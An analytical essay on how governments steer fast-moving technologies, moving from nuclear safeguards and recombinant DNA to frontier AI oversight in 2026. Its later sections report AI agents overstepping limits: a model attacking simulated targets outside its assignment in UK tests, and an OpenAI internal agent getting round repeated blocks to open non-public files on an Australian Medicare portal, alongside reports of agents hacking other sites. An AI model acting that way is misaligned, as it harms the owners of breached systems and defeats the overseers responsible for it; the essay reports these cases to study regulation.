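Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapons usually use about 90%. Raising the share takes an enrichment plant, often with thousands of centrifuges. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and must be separated in a chemical plant. The table compares nuclear material with software on each property.

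| Property | Nuclear material | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of actors | Governments and a few big firms; four companies do nearly all commercial enrichment | Millions of programmers, plus some very large companies |
| Organisation | State agencies and licensed operators | Companies, but also loose groups without formal members |
| Visibility | Reactors are conspicuous and plants leave traces; small centrifuge plants are easier to hide | Writing and copying are almost invisible; selling is not |
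| Scarcity of inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium are very scarce | Most programs need only an ordinary computer |
| Ease of copying | Each kilogram takes new production, but designs can leak | Perfect copies cost almost nothing |
| Ability to move abroad | Plants take years to build and need a host government | Files cross borders in seconds; companies move more slowly |
| Dependence on the state | High, through licences, public money and military use | Low for independent programmers, higher for public contractors |

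Nuclear material is easier to control than software on every property, but the knowledge of how to make it is more like software. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a supplier to the enrichment industry. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Governments can still limit what people do with leaked designs by controlling the material.

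A government has much more influence over companies that sell software than over programs that people give away. While PGP spread freely, the American company Netscape obeyed the same export rules and offered foreign customers a web browser with weaker encryption. Netscape had an address, managers who could go to prison and a business to lose. The European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, uses similar leverage by covering foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

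### What nuclear safeguards have and have not prevented

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a system of inspections known as safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check these declarations against what they find, and use seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect quickly whether a state has diverted enough material for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Safeguards are designed to detect diversion, and other governments have to respond to it.

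In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine are known or believed to have them today. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to safeguards, since alliances, cost and lack of interest also kept countries from building a bomb. But several governments that wanted weapons spent heavily to produce material in secret, which suggests that inspections made it risky to use declared material.

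Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted regular inspections of its declared material while it worked on enrichment at undeclared sites. The IAEA discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1990 Iraq had also begun a secret plan to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards, but bombing during the war interrupted it. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and collect environmental samples.

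Inspections did detect a problem in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some of the plutonium probably came from spent fuel that the inspectors had been monitoring. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so its inspections did not cover their weapons programmes.

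Iran shows that a state can come close to having a nuclear bomb while under inspection. By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. For months after the Israeli and American air strikes that June, inspectors could not verify where the material was.

### Which failures more resources would cure

Voß, Newig and colleagues (2007) distinguish three problems that make steering sustainable development difficult, and these also apply to technologies. Goals can be ambivalent, because people disagree about what they want or want things that conflict. Knowledge can be uncertain, because society, technology and nature interact in ways that nobody can fully predict. Power can be distributed among many actors, so that none can carry out a solution alone.

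Extra money and staff do little to resolve ambivalent goals. The encryption that protects a bank's customers also protects criminals. More experts could have told American officials what each option would cost, but could not have decided how much privacy was worth. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar conflict because it promises its members peaceful nuclear technology, and an enrichment plant can also produce material for weapons. Money helps mainly when the disagreement is about money, because the government can then compensate the losers. When values conflict, the parties may at least agree on a vague principle and negotiate the details later.

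More resources can reduce some kinds of uncertainty. Iraq's hidden plants already existed, so inspectors with wider access and better samples might have found them earlier. But officials in 1991 could not have learned, however much research they funded, how many people would soon want encryption for online shopping. Voß and colleagues argue that steering has to cope with this kind of uncertainty and with unintended consequences. Governments can do this by taking small steps, watching the results and choosing reversible rules.

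Distributed power is often the hardest problem to judge, because money can solve it in some cases but not in others. A government can pay a company to test its products, but a larger budget would not have given the IAEA the authority to enter North Korean sites. Scharpf (1991), in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*, describes modern states as increasingly dependent on other countries and domestic groups, with whom they have to negotiate. Creating new powers then requires the consent of those who already hold power. The Additional Protocol, for example, binds only governments that accept it. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

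## How the speed of a technology affects steering

The IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997 in response to the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme six years earlier. The delay was tolerable partly because enrichment plants take years to build, so inspectors in 1997 were still looking for much the same things as in 1991. If a technology changes faster, a government that takes six years to respond may end up regulating products that are no longer made.

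### Deutsch's four quantities

The political scientist Karl Deutsch used ideas from cybernetics to analyse the pursuit of moving targets in *The Nerves of Government* (1963). He pointed out that the word "government" comes from a Greek root for the steersman's art. A helmsman compares the ship's position with its course and corrects the difference. Deutsch thought governments need the same kind of information, including the actual rather than intended results of their latest steps.

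His definitions appear at length in Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, a conference paper that sketches a model of the United States Congress based on his book. Deutsch held that success depends on four quantities:

- **Load** is the extent and speed of the target's movement relative to the government.
- **Lag** is the time between receiving information about the target's position and carrying out the corresponding step.
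- **Gain** is the amount by which behaviour actually changes with each corrective step.
- **Lead** is the distance between the target's last observed position and the position the government correctly predicts for it.

More load or more lag always lowers the chance of success, and more lead always raises it. More gain helps up to a point, after which it can do harm.

Lag includes the time policymakers take to notice a new situation and reach a decision, which is longer when they consult more people. It also includes the time orders take to reach officials and citizens, and the time those people need to change their habits. A government can therefore decide quickly and still have a long lag.

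Deutsch did not give a formula, but a simple one follows if the target moves at a steady speed and the government's correction is exactly the size it intended:

miss = load × lag − lead

Suppose ten new products enter a market every month, and an agency that counts the products needs six months to arrange enough inspections for them. If it plans for the number it counted, it will be 60 products behind by the time it acts. If it correctly predicts 30 of the new arrivals, it will be 30 behind. Cutting the lag to three months would have the same effect, so an agency that cannot act faster can try to predict more of the growth.

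### Why a strong response can overshoot

Engineers define gain as the amount of correction for an error of a given size. American Scientist's *Everything Is Under Control* gives the example of a car whose controller should hold its speed at 60 but can't do so uphill. If the controller makes up for accumulated errors, it might then take the car down the other side at 80. Correcting for accumulated errors tends to make a system swing back and forth around its target.

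The same thing can happen to a government with a long lag. For example, an agency might be 16 inspectors short and each year hire the full number listed in last year's staffing report. Its shortage then runs 16, 16, 0. In the fourth year it acts on the previous year's report, which still shows a shortage of 16, and ends up with 16 inspectors too many. Two years later it dismisses them, and the year after that it dismisses another 16, which leaves it 16 short again, and the cycle repeats.

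If the agency corrects only a quarter of the reported shortage each year, the yearly shortages are 16, 16, 12, 8, 5 and 3. The smaller correction is slower at first but never overshoots. The full correction would have worked perfectly if the report had been up to date, so the longer the lag, the smaller the correction must be to avoid overshooting. An official could also avoid the problem by counting the recruits already in training, because that count predicts next year's staff.

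Governments facing a fast-moving technology are tempted to catch up with a drastic rule. The example suggests that such a rule is particularly risky when it is based on old information, although a real government would usually notice its mistake sooner than the agency in the example does.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments tend to act late. While a technology is young enough to control, people cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

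The legal scholar Edward Parson explains the reasoning in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only after firms have built it into products and people have adjusted their lives to them. By then the firms and their customers have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

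A government's steering capacity rises at first as it learns, while its steering potential falls as the technology becomes entrenched. The figures below are invented. Capacity is the share of the harm that officials know how to prevent, multiplied by the share that anyone could still prevent at an acceptable cost.

| Years since launch | Officials know how to prevent | Still preventable (ceiling on potential) | Capacity |
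|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 8 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| 12 | 95% | 20% | 19% |

Steering capacity rises only until entrenchment reduces it by more than officials' learning adds. A government that waits until year 12, when it is nearly certain what to do, achieves less than one that acts in year 4 with half the knowledge. The third column gives only an upper limit on steering potential, because even unlimited research in year 0 might not reveal what the harms will be.

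Parson thinks early knowledge of a technology's effects is often better than Collingridge assumed, because a new product may cause harm in a familiar way, such as by burning fuel or leaving toxic waste. Most of the successes in the forty years of environmental and safety regulation he reviews involved familiar harms. Regulators still lagged, and millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up, but they caught up. He adds that catching up late counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without suddenly collapsing.

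The hardest environmental cases involved a kind of harm that scientists had only just identified. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in large-scale use when chemists worked out in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer. Parson expects such discoveries to predict delay better than the novelty of a technology does. He also expects trouble where the harm depends mostly on how people use a versatile product, and where one name covers many different activities, because a rule aimed at the name may miss the activities that cause the harm. He puts artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology in this last group.

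### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Genetic engineering is the best-known case of a technology that was controlled before its risks were known. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured at a summer school in Sicily on combining DNA from a bacterial virus with DNA from a monkey tumour virus. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side of the debate, describes how about eighty participants then argued until around midnight about the possible hazards.

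On 26 July 1974 Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to voluntarily stop two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, one gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether either kind was dangerous.

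The letter also called for a conference, which took place at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The participants refined the ban and partly lifted it, as *Trust in Science* notes. They agreed that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and that its effectiveness "should match the estimated risk as closely as possible" (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this idea that were binding on the researchers it funded. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories, and some work required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

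Under the definition used here, only the guidelines count as steering, because the scientists chose the moratorium themselves. But the moratorium made the government's task easier. The NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after the letter, and for part of that time scientists held off on the most worrying experiments. In Deutsch's terms the load was close to zero, so the lag did little harm. There were also few companies to object. Genentech, founded to exploit the technique, was two months old when the guidelines appeared.

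Parson attributes the result to strong control under weak knowledge. Public agencies paid for most of the research, so they could set conditions, and the scientists belonged to a small network and knew one another. He compares this with a later worry that particle colliders might set off a catastrophe. Nobody needed a moratorium in that case because the two colliders were years from completion.

It is harder to say whether the controls were right. No disaster followed, but Parson concedes that the assessments may have been sound or the scientists may have been lucky. The biologist James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regret the moratorium and campaigned against legislation. If the risk was always tiny, as he thought, the response was stricter than necessary. The NIH began to loosen the guidelines at the end of 1978, which limited the harm from any excess.

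### The cost of lag under the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, without specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties of companies that develop general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and the Commission received the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The 24 months between entry into force and enforcement are close to the 23 months that recombinant DNA took, but AI developers did not stop work in the meantime.

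Estimating the effect of the lag requires a measure of how fast the technology advances. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, publishes one called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put the doubling time at about seven months over 2019 to 2025, but at 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall in between. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (June 2026) says the horizon doubles roughly every four months.

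If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) in 24 months:

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4 months | 64-fold | 8-fold |
| 89 days | about 300-fold | 17-fold |

Halving the lag reduces the growth factor to its square root, so each month saved matters more when the technology moves faster. The 24 months also exclude negotiation. ChatGPT appeared about 44 months before enforcement began, and even a measure growing at the slowest rate in the table would increase 78-fold in that time.

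These figures are extrapolations, and nobody has observed a 64-fold or 300-fold rise. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The results are also sensitive to small corrections. METR's January 2026 table lists 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. At that pace the horizon would grow 87-fold in 24 months. In March METR corrected its estimates, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the later model's estimate by the full 20% and left the earlier one unchanged, the 24-month figure would drop to 48-fold.

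Task length does not measure risk either. A model that can finish a 16-hour programming job is not 16 times as dangerous as one that can finish a one-hour job, because the danger depends on what people use it for and what safeguards they have to get past. The calculation shows how outdated a rule may be if its authors had the models of 2024 in mind. A rule that requires developers to test whatever they release goes out of date much more slowly than one that lists particular abilities.

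### Why later potential can be lower than present capacity

In the earlier inspection example, doubling the staff only kept pace with a market that doubled. If the target grows faster, a government that uses the delay to equip itself can still end up less able to steer it. Suppose an agency can carry out 80% of the safety tests that new products need today. Over the next two years, the amount of testing needed grows tenfold, and the agency could at most quadruple its output with the time and money available. Its potential at the end of two years is then 80% × 4/10 = 32% of the tests, well below its capacity today.

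How fast a government can expand its means of steering depends partly on its spare resources. Deutsch measured a political system's "learning capacity" by comparing its uncommitted resources with the range of responses that a new problem requires. If all of an agency's inspectors have full schedules, it can't move any of them to an unfamiliar product, however well it understands the danger.

Sometimes a single event lowers steering potential. Before Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, American officials had only him to negotiate with, but after the release no new law or budget could recall the copies.

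Analysts who compare a planned agency of 2028 with the industry of 2026 will therefore overstate what the agency can do. The government can also slow the technology, as the scientists did in 1974, which lowers the load while it builds up its own means. This requires control over the people doing the work, and the government may need to use that control before it is sure of the danger.

### Foresight and safety margins

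Foresight gives governments more lead time. The OECD's 2024 *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* has five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. Strategic intelligence, which includes forecasting and technology assessment, most directly helps a government see where a technology is going.

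Efforts to assess technologies in advance have a mixed record at best. Parson writes that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely guided decisions ahead of time in the way their inventors hoped, and have moved on to easier questions or turned into procedural requirements. He suggests more exploratory assessments, in which experts ask how people might want to use a new capability and state how uncertain they are. Forecasts probably do better when the question is narrow. The 14-day limit on embryo research, which Parliament set 26 years before it began to matter, is one such success.

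Deutsch noted that lead also depends on how much inaccuracy a government can tolerate. A wide safety margin makes a rough prediction good enough. Genus and Stirling find several remedies in Collingridge's work, including choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from mistakes. Parson cites nuclear power stations and airliners, in which several independent safeguards must all fail before an accident becomes a catastrophe. Engineers can add these safeguards without knowing exactly which failure will come first, though Parson acknowledges that some may turn out to be excessive or useless.

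### Delegated and provisional rules

Parliaments are slow, so letting a specialised body change the details of a rule can reduce lag. Parson recommends controls that regulators can tighten or loosen as they learn, and more authority for technically competent agencies, including some power to decide which activities a rule covers. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission change the amount of computing power that brings a model under the Act's strictest duties.

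The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, offers some evidence that flexible rules work. Its members can speed up the reduction of a substance already listed by a joint decision, which binds all of them six months after formal notice without new ratification. The original treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. The first agreement came 13 years after the danger was discovered, the second three years later, and the third two years after that. Flexible rules were only part of the reason for the faster pace, since by then chemical companies had developed substitutes and scientists had found the ozone hole over Antarctica.

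Rules made early rest on weak knowledge, so some will be wrong. Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad (2019), in *The tentative governance of emerging science and technology*, call governance tentative when it is deliberately provisional and open to revision, with room for experiments and learning. This limits the damage from errors but does not make them less likely. Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people can discover that it was wrong and change it cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he therefore favoured keeping several technical options open, and preferred systems of many small units to systems of a few very large ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure.

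Governments sometimes loosen a strict provisional rule as they gain experience. American officials did this with the NIH guidelines, and again in 2017, when the government ended a pause in funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous, begun in 2014, and introduced a special review for such experiments. Neither case is strong evidence that the rules prevented harm, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. Provisional rules are less useful when the early rule is too lax and the technology is easy to copy, because tightening the rule later does not undo the consequences.

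### Predictability and accountability

Flexible rules have drawbacks for the people subject to them. A company building a factory to last twenty years wants to know what the law will require in ten, and may invest less if officials can change the requirements at any time. Delegation also moves decisions away from elected politicians. Parson accepts that his proposals would shift some authority from democratic to technocratic processes, and raise questions about legitimacy and how firms could challenge a decision. Deutsch counted consultation as part of the lag, so a government in a hurry will be tempted to shorten consultation.

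Parson replies that the alternatives are worse. He argues that current procedures look increasingly ineffective and that prominent people, including industry figures, already call for outright bans on some technologies, so adjustable rules are a middle way. This answers the charge that his proposals are radical, but it barely addresses who would be accountable for an agency's mistakes.

Legislators can supply part of the missing answer by fixing the goal and the limits of the agency's discretion in the law, and by keeping a veto. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the Commission's changes to the computing threshold. A veto adds a few months of lag, far less than a new statute would. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge himself cared about accountability and wanted people outside the established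 interests to have more influence over technology. A decision that is easy to reverse leaves more for the next parliament to decide than one that has already committed billions.

Officials can also use flexibility in only one direction. Parson cites Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters, who argue that when nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable, political pressure leads officials to choose optimistic estimates, and the fishery is overexploited despite laws meant to protect it. The same pressure could lead officials to only ever relax a revisable safety rule. Legislators can make this harder by stating in the law what evidence would justify loosening the rule and what evidence would require tightening it, which also lets companies know what to expect. With a new technology, however, legislators may not yet know what evidence to ask for.

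## What governments can steer in frontier AI today

Governments can steer frontier AI more easily during training, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they need large data centres and scarce chips. Steering becomes harder once a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work), because anyone can then copy the model.

This section estimates governments' steering capacity as of early December 2026, meaning their ability to ensure that somebody finds and stops dangerous behaviour by a frontier model before it does serious harm. Powers that a government has only announced do not count. To achieve this outcome, a government has to learn what developers are doing, set rules that bind them and enforce those rules. It also has to coordinate with other states, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States or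 China. In the policy capacity framework, learning relies most on analytical skill, enforcement on operational skill, and rule-setting and coordination on political skill.

### Learning what developers are doing

The British government learns about frontier AI mainly by testing it. It founded the AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. By its own account, the institute has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They try to get models to do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks, often before the models are released to the public. The Next Web (September 2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's flagship model without the company's filters against cyber misuse. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an unrequested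 attack on simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model.

The institute could run this test only because OpenAI let it. No British law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute early access, five months after agreeing to such testing at a summit in Britain. Access improved later that year, but a developer can still decide which version the institute sees and for how long.

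The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also depends on voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, but it can test open-weight models without permission. In September 2025 it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) built on one of these models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models in the comparison.

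The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, which its AI Office supervises under the AI Act. The office has more than 125 staff by the Commission's count, though many work on research policy and innovation. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them 29 August and describes two sets. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the office can test a model itself.

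China's regulators learn about models from the companies that want to launch them. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern content, such as forbidden political material or discrimination. The authorities therefore probably know more about what a public chatbot will write than about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

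Most of these methods concern a model that a company has released or is about to release. A government learns much less from them about what a company does with a model internally.

### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look up public spending on medicines. The model got round repeated blocks and opened non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks later. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), investigators had found no sign that the model had reached patients' records.

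In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reconstructs from them who knew what and when. Its dates divide the delay into four stages:

| Stage | Australian dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet logged the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
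| OpenAI had logged it but not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The government had OpenAI's email, but the portal was still online | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| The national cyber agency knew, but the Prime Minister's office did not | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

The first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum, because OpenAI may have logged the breach shortly before 12 August.

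OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* says the review began after OpenAI discovered that other agents of its own had hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. The email to the Australian government reached an inbox for security tips from the public at 2.42 am. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it some 35 hours later during a daily check. They confirmed the problem on 15 September, rated its impact as low, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber agency) and took the portal offline that evening. Australia's AI Safety Institute, set up by the government that year to test and analyse new models, heard about it only on 19 September.

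Officials also had to guess what OpenAI would do next. On 18 September an aide to the responsible minister learned from news reports how soon the company planned to publish such incidents, and asked Services Australia whether this one was among them.

In Deutsch's terms, the government's lag was only five days, because it had no information to act on for the 83 days before that. If OpenAI had been obliged to report the breach within five days of logging it, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. This would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know about the breach either. Shortening those would require the company to monitor its agents while they work or the government to monitor its own servers more closely.

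Closer government monitoring might have helped, but there is little sign that it would have found the breach at the time. OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

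One case cannot show how long the delay typically is. The breach did little damage, and officials would probably have noticed a destructive attack much sooner. But the known cases may also look better than the typical case, since many are known because a company chose to reveal them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters had reported it.

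### Setting binding rules

The European Union and China have binding rules for general-purpose AI. The United States has them only in some states, and Britain has none written for frontier models.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers. All providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, tell companies that build products on the model about its abilities and limits, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act sets stricter duties for models that could cause large-scale harm, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations could do so. Developers of these models must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does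 not exempt a developer from these duties. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

The EU can also add a narrow rule fairly quickly. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by turning photographs of real people into sexualised images. A ban on AI systems that make such images without consent began to apply on 2 December 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. This was about eleven months after the outcry, less than half the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the first duties for general-purpose models. Legislators had an easier task because they could amend an existing Act and hardly anyone defended the practice.

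China issues many short rules through its ministries. It began with recommendation algorithms in March 2022, followed by synthetic images and voices in January 2023, generative AI services in August 2023, labels for AI-made content in September 2025, and chatbots that imitate human companions in July 2026. Each rule covers one kind of service, so officials can respond to a new product without waiting for a general AI law. But the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's internal research model.

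The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) lists the accord's main promises as internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Signing was voluntary, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

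State legislatures have gone further. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois regulates users of AI as well as makers of products. Since 1 January 2026, it has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants. The federal government may weaken such laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

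The British government's September 2026 *Artificial intelligence update* listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

None of these rules would probably have obliged OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, even if it had happened where they apply. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent reading non-public statistics probably meets neither definition. The EU's code of practice comes closer, because its signatories promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days of learning of them. It is debatable whether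 this breach was serious, since Australian officials rated its impact as low.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers this model, because the Act mainly regulates models that a company has placed on the European market, and this one was unreleased. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab48 reports. The courts have not yet decided how far the rules apply to a model that only its developer uses.

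### Enforcing the rules

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the four governments over companies based elsewhere. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

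No fine or order against a provider of a general-purpose model had become public by early December 2026, four months after the Commission's powers took effect. No regulator could have finished a serious investigation in four months, so this is weak evidence of the Commission's capacity. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, is a better guide. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. On the same timetable, proceedings that began at the end of 2026 would lead to a fine at the end of 2028, when the model in question would be several generations old.

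*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. The rules would stop companies from escaping fines by dragging out a case, but they would not make the office work faster.

The first requests for information also show how enforcement can start gently. The office titled them "Simple request for information", a type of request that usually comes before a formal demand. Mondaq explains that for some AI systems a company need not answer a simple request, but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The Act's rules are stricter for providers of general-purpose models, who can also be fined for ignoring a request.

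American enforcement relies on older laws. On 30 September 2026, an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, confirmed an industry-wide investigation to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). The FTC can demand documents and sue companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. These powers could give the White House accord some indirect force. If a company advertised that it was keeping the accord's promises but secretly broke them, the FTC might call that deception, although this argument is untested.

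European regulators have already used older laws to act on AI products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy information and an age check. In January 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X over the Grok images under an online safety law. These cases concern privacy and illegal content, and neither authority could have used the same law to make a company test whether its model can break into computers.

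Criminal law may not cover an AI agent that enters a government system without permission. Hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain access, and OpenAI's researchers had only asked for information about medicines. When a journalist asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

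Chinese regulators act faster and more often. They can order a company to correct or suspend a service, and they run campaigns against particular abuses. The Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, but it did not say how many illegal products it had missed. The campaign is weak evidence about frontier AI because it targeted small apps and offending content more than the training of powerful models. Companies also adapt before a rule takes effect. The South China Morning Post (July 2026) reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two firms, among the largest, were withdrawing the feature ahead of the deadline.

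### Coordinating with other states

The AI Office can send requests to American and Chinese companies because they sell in the EU. Outside its own market, a government needs the help of other governments. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Both also belong to an international network of such bodies that shares testing methods, but no member can compel a company in another country to cooperate.

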